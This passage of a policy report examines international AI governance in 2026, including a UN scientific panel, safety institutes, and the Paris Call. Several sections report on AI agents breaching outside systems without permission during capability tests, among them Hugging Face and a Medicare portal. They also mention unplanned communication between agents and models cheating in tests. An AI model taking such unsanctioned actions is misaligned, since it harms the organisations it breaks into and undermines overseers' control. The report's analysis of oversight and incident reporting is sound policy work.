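The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only five months before the Global Dialogue opened in July, so their first report gave preliminary findings instead of a full assessment. They responded faster to the Hugging Face break-in that summer, publishing a brief about two months later.

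The United States forced a vote on the panel's membership, and the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 member states did not vote, so the result is clearer evidence of US isolation than of active worldwide support.

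The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. The panel cannot do that, since it cannot even recommend policies. The objection makes more sense as a refusal to let the UN become the place where such rules might later be developed. Trump has since rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's report on the Shenzhen meeting, although in Shenzhen he also said that "we have to watch" the technology.

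Governments meet once a year at the **Global Dialogue**, first in Geneva in July 2026 and next in New York in 2027. They do not negotiate binding rules, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said at the opening session that AI governance must put people at the centre. "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, researchers and civil society groups take part alongside governments.

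The Atlantic Council's article, written in Geneva that month, describes a quieter conversation among participants about the practical infrastructure that trustworthy AI needs and how countries, companies and researchers could work together to put agreed principles into practice. It says participants also recognised that excluding many countries threatens AI's future. The meeting has therefore let more countries be heard, but it is too early to say whether any of them will test or regulate AI differently as a result.

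### Should the forum be small or universal?

Supporters of small groups argue that a few capable states can share sensitive results and act fast. Supporters of a universal forum reply that a body without China, or without most of the world, cannot set rules that bind everyone. The record supports each position less than its advocates might expect.

Small groups share more secrets, but the Network may already be too large for the most sensitive material. The United States and Britain tested unreleased models as a pair, and Britain and Canada chose the Five Eyes for sensitive reports. Sharing can fail even between two countries, as when the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from Britain, its closest partner in this work. When deciding whether to share a dangerous finding, a government seems to care more about its own interests at that moment than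 about how many members the group has.

The Network was set up much faster than the UN's scientific panel. It launched six months after the Seoul statement of intent, while the UN took about 17 months to appoint the panel's members after first formally promising the panel in September 2024. The difference in speed after that is less clear. The Network took 20 months to complete its first guide, and the UN panel published preliminary findings within about five months.

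The figures suggest that a universal mandate need not make the work slow, though these tasks are too different to conclude that the UN works faster. The panel's 40 scientists can agree on a text without approval from 193 governments. The delays came earlier, while governments negotiated what the panel should be.

The international forums that include China have not bound anyone. The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are voluntary, and the UN's bodies produce summaries. Groups without China cannot bind it. The binding rules on frontier models come from governments acting alone or within the EU. The EU's AI Act covers a Chinese company that offers its model in Europe, whether or not China had any say in the law. It does not cover models that the company uses only in China or that the Chinese state develops in secret. Binding rules on those would require an agreement with Beijing.

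The number of members a forum needs depends on its task. Two governments are enough for a warning about an escaped AI agent, if they are the right two. Testing safeguards in fifty languages takes many more countries, most of which will never build a frontier model. An agreed limit on dangerous capabilities would need at least the United States and China, and eventually any other country able to build a model with those capabilities.

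The size of the forum is also not the main obstacle to that last agreement. China and the United States already have seats at the UN, and the United States has used its seat to oppose the panel. Adding members to the Network or powers to the Global Dialogue would not change that position. The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly, so two-way talks may currently have the best chance of producing a rule that both countries follow, although other countries would have no say in it.

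## How did these arrangements perform in the AI incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, in several cases during tests of the agents' abilities. The victims, the companies or the testers discovered the intrusions themselves. There is no public sign that the Network passed on a warning, or that any government institute took part in the inquiry into the best-documented case, the breach of Hugging Face. Governments have since called for shared incident reports, but they have not agreed who must report what, to whom, or by when.

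### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and stopped it two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

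Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said it had told law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. About ten days had passed since the intrusion, and the Journal reported that OpenAI had confirmed its role to Hugging Face only that week.

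News of the breach therefore spread through a police report, two companies' websites and direct contact between them. For several days the victim investigated an unknown attacker, while the company that could have identified it either did not know or had not said.

OpenAI could have warned others much earlier. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the breach first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents communicated with each other in an unexpected way in May and caused an outage in an internal system in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. A warning in May might have helped other companies and testers check their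 own systems before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed.

### Who investigated?

OpenAI chose the outside investigators, and the ones it named in an update on 29 July did not include a government institute (OpenAI, 2026). The security company CrowdStrike was helping OpenAI establish what the agents had done, and two private research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing the models' behaviour.

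METR and Redwood published a 91-page account on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. This gave the public a detailed account from outside the company, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the signs in May and the days after the attack, when OpenAI had not yet told Hugging Face. METR and Redwood could explain how the agents worked together, but they were not asked to judge how well OpenAI had warned others.

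A government institute might have insisted on a longer period. The UK institute had also been studying models that cheat in tests, so it knew the field well. But without legal powers, it would have needed OpenAI's permission to see the records, as METR and Redwood did, and OpenAI could have set the same limits.

The UN's scientific panel examined the breach, but its brief was written months afterwards, too late to serve as a warning. When the brief appeared, Secretary-General Guterres encouraged experts from frontier companies and AI safety institutes to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). This could give the institutes a part in future assessments.

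### The other companies and the Medicare portal

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations. The news agency Anadolu reported that the earliest breach happened in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

Another incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, a delay of between ten days and almost six weeks. Australia had its own institute, a seat in the Network and an agreement with Britain to share information on AI security risks, but none of these required an American company to notify the Australian government.

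Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. The publicity over Hugging Face may have led other companies to check their records, or made them more willing to publish what they already knew. The order of events doesn't prove this, but if so, one victim's decision to go public did more to reveal the incidents than any formal channel.

### The UK institute's own incident

The UK institute also lost control of agents during a cyber evaluation. From 25 to 28 July, the agents took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), their attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

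UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In a review of 122 runs, the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs (about 8%). Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in versions that customers cannot buy. Willison adds that the models' safety filters were off, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the commercial versions would take such actions.

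UK AISI publicly disclosed the problem on 4 August, a week after noticing it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed further cases the same day. On 1 October, UK AISI described the security changes it had since made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

The institute was faster than OpenAI at each step, but its task was easier because it had far less activity to examine and no successful break-in to deal with.

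The agents began misbehaving four days after OpenAI announced that its own agents had escaped from a test. Britain's leading testers knew, or could have known, that this kind of failure was possible, yet they took up to three days to notice it in their own systems. OpenAI did not publish its technical report until a month later, so the institute may have lacked the details it needed to check its own set-up. A confidential alert between testers could fill this kind of gap.

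### Was anyone supposed to raise the alarm?

Nobody had given the Network the job of responding in July, and its members had no emergency contact system to activate, so it would be unfair to say that it failed. The institutes' agreements with companies mainly concern models approaching release, but the Hugging Face breach happened inside a company's own research environment.

The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the reports go to a regulator, which may have no reason to alert a tester in London or a health agency in Canberra. Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS argues in *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) that the Hugging Face breach exposed deep flaws in AI's regulatory structures as well as in the companies' own security.

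The objection is a better defense of the institutes' staff than of the governments. In Seoul, ministers had already named models that escape human oversight as a severe risk. A few months later, the scientists who met in Venice proposed an international body to handle incident reports and emergency plans. Governments therefore had a description of the danger and a proposal for dealing with it almost two years before the breach, but they used the Network for measurement instead.

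The UK institute has at least learned from such incidents, which prompted its simulated test of GPT-6 Astra.

### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the leaders' statement on controlling frontier models at the UN headquarters in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text.

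The leaders made three requests:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
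- **UN members** should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution for standards and verification.

The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing, a word that goes further than anything in the four summits' joint texts. But they did not promise to pass laws requiring it, so a company could read the request as advice to adopt a strict internal rule.

The number of signatory countries grew after the launch. The launch text has 22 names, and the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), puts the number of countries at 20. Finland has two names on the list, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, the signatories were 21 countries and the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 13 October, more than 30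 countries had signed, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

In September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join the first appeal to make testing of frontier models mandatory. Of the Network's ten members, only Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission were on the launch list. The appeal therefore lacked the governments with the most experience of such testing. Britain's absence was surprising, since Andy Burnham had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

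### A new international body, or better-connected institutes?

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The idea is ambitious because a body of that kind would check whether countries kept their promises. This would be harder for AI than for nuclear material, which inspectors can count and seal. A company can copy a model in a few hours, and reliable methods for verifying how someone trained or used it are still a research problem.

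The leaders asked only that UN members "explore" such an institution, and Hindustan Times notes that governments would still have to negotiate the details.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a treaty would take too long, because companies could carry on undisturbed through years of talks. He thinks politicians are losing control of the companies, not of a technology. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European rules and laws against hacking, and to make developers liable. He says the reckless behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

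His proposal needs no new treaty. But hacking laws usually apply to people who intend to break in, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Prosecutors might struggle to convict anyone over that breach. Civil liability looks more promising, because courts can often award damages for carelessness. Heavy penalties could also make a company slower to admit that an unexplained attack was its own, unless the law rewarded prompt reporting.

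Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes on internet governance, supports mandatory testing but doubts the need for a single global overseer. He points to the Morris worm, a program that disrupted much of the internet in 1988. The first response was fragmented, and the American coordination centre that followed never became a world authority. Other countries, companies and sectors set up their own emergency teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began linking them to exchange information. He thinks AI institutes could develop in the same way, by investigating incidents close to where they occur and sharing what they learn.

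A modest network suits the problem in July better than an inspectorate does. Testers needed to hear quickly what had happened at OpenAI, and such a network could have carried that information. The institutes already know each other and share software, so they could start with a list of contacts and an agreed reporting form.

The comparison's weakness is that the information comes from different parties. A company that suffers a computer attack can usually see at least some of the damage, and it benefits from sharing information with others. In July, the most important records belonged to the company that had caused the damage. Hugging Face could describe the intrusion but could not identify its source. A network of institutes would face the same problem unless companies had to tell it what their agents had done. Komaitis does want institutes to have controlled access to models, and to be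 accredited as able to protect sensitive material.

Canada has floated a third idea, a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney has discussed the board with other leaders. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading this effort, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic laws and to C$150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

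### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord's strength is its membership, which includes Google, Meta, xAI and the main supplier of AI chips. An auditor examining OpenAI's controls in May might have asked why agents were communicating in ways nobody had planned. But the accord, as reported, deals with how a company supervises itself. Hugging Face would not have learned through it who was behind the attack, and other governments have no role in it. The planned US–China incident channel is separate and has no published rules on what to report.

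### The Paris Call of 9 November

Emmanuel Macron then tried to bring governments and companies into one agreement. On 9 November, he hosted a meeting of about 50 participants at the Élysée Palace and by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), it continued discussions that political leaders and AI executives had held at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

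#### Who signed?

It is uncertain whether Britain signed, because the official lists of signatories disagree. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that the Canadian government named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch government's list, published on Government.nl, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The leaders of those three countries attended the meeting, so the Dutch list may include participants who had not signed, or the three may have joined after Canada drew up its list.

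Some reports mention seven companies. That is the number whose executives attended, according to the French presidency, and more companies signed than attended.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion but did not sign. The EU, which has the strongest legal powers over the companies in question, had no official representative, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. NDTV (2026) quotes Macron as saying that he had secured commitments "from everyone", which is hard to reconcile with the list of signatories.

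The Paris Call covers fewer leading developers than the Seoul commitments did. Only five of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul are on the Canadian list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Hugging Face also signed the Paris Call, so both the victim and the source of the July breach have now signed it.

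#### What is new since Seoul?

The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for the Paris text, but the two differ on almost every point.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes promises | Companies | Governments, companies and researchers |
| Limits on risk | Each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk | No thresholds |
| Stopping a model | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep the risk below its threshold | Mechanisms to shut down a model, including during training and internal use; no stated trigger |
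| Outside evaluation | Companies consider it "as appropriate" | Developers support qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Publication | A safety framework, and each model's capabilities and limitations | Capabilities, limitations and known risks; non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and a shared public repository |
| Incidents | No reporting deadline | Early warning and a shared way to classify incidents; no reporting deadline |
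| Whistleblowers | No specific promise | Governments will offer confidential channels |
| Deadline | Frameworks due by the next summit | None |

**Evaluation.** The promise to publish test findings in a common format is the most useful addition for the institutes. The signatories name the Network as a body that can help make results comparable, which could bring its methods into wider use. A shared repository would also let outsiders compare companies without relying on the companies' own descriptions of their safety. The promise to accept independent evaluators is weaker because the signatories qualified it twice, the second time with "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already works with one chosen tester may therefore not have to change anything.

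In another clause, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This could matter a great deal in the EU, which has such rules. The clause requires little of companies where the government has set none.

**Shutdown.** The Paris text applies to training and internal use, which the July breach showed to be necessary. The Seoul commitments mainly concern whether to develop or deploy a model, while OpenAI's agents did their damage in a test. But in Paris the companies promised only to have a way of stopping a model "within their control". They did not say when they would use it, and the Seoul promise was stricter in this respect. OpenAI's agents were apparently active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them, and the ability to stop them would not have helped until somebody noticed.

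The part of the Paris text on incidents responds most directly to the events of the summer. It covers serious cyber and "AI control" incidents and "material precursor signals", which could describe what OpenAI's staff saw in May. However, the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening the existing arrangements and will explore whether a new mechanism would help.

The text also mentions alerts between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies, but leaves out victims that are neither governments nor AI companies. Suppose an agent that Northgate is testing gets into the records of a private hospital abroad. Northgate could tell its own government, which could tell the hospital's government, but nobody would have promised to tell the hospital. Even a good rule would depend on the company recognising an early sign of an incident, which OpenAI failed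 to do.

#### Does it lack force?

Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and she notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) says the French presidency's statement gives no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's contents, but he told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

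These criticisms are justified, but the lack of deadlines is a problem as well as the lack of penalties. The Seoul commitments also had no penalties, yet they led several companies to publish safety frameworks, because they set a deadline and anyone could check whether it was met. The Paris signatories made at least two promises that outsiders could check, the public repository and the whistleblower channels, but set no deadline for either.

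The next chance to add one may be the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. According to Libnanews, Burnham offered the UK institute's expertise at the Paris meeting and wants AI to be a leading subject of Britain's presidency. He could raise incident reports there with the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, but their agreement is far from certain. Even Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who supported more exchanges on risk assessment, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.
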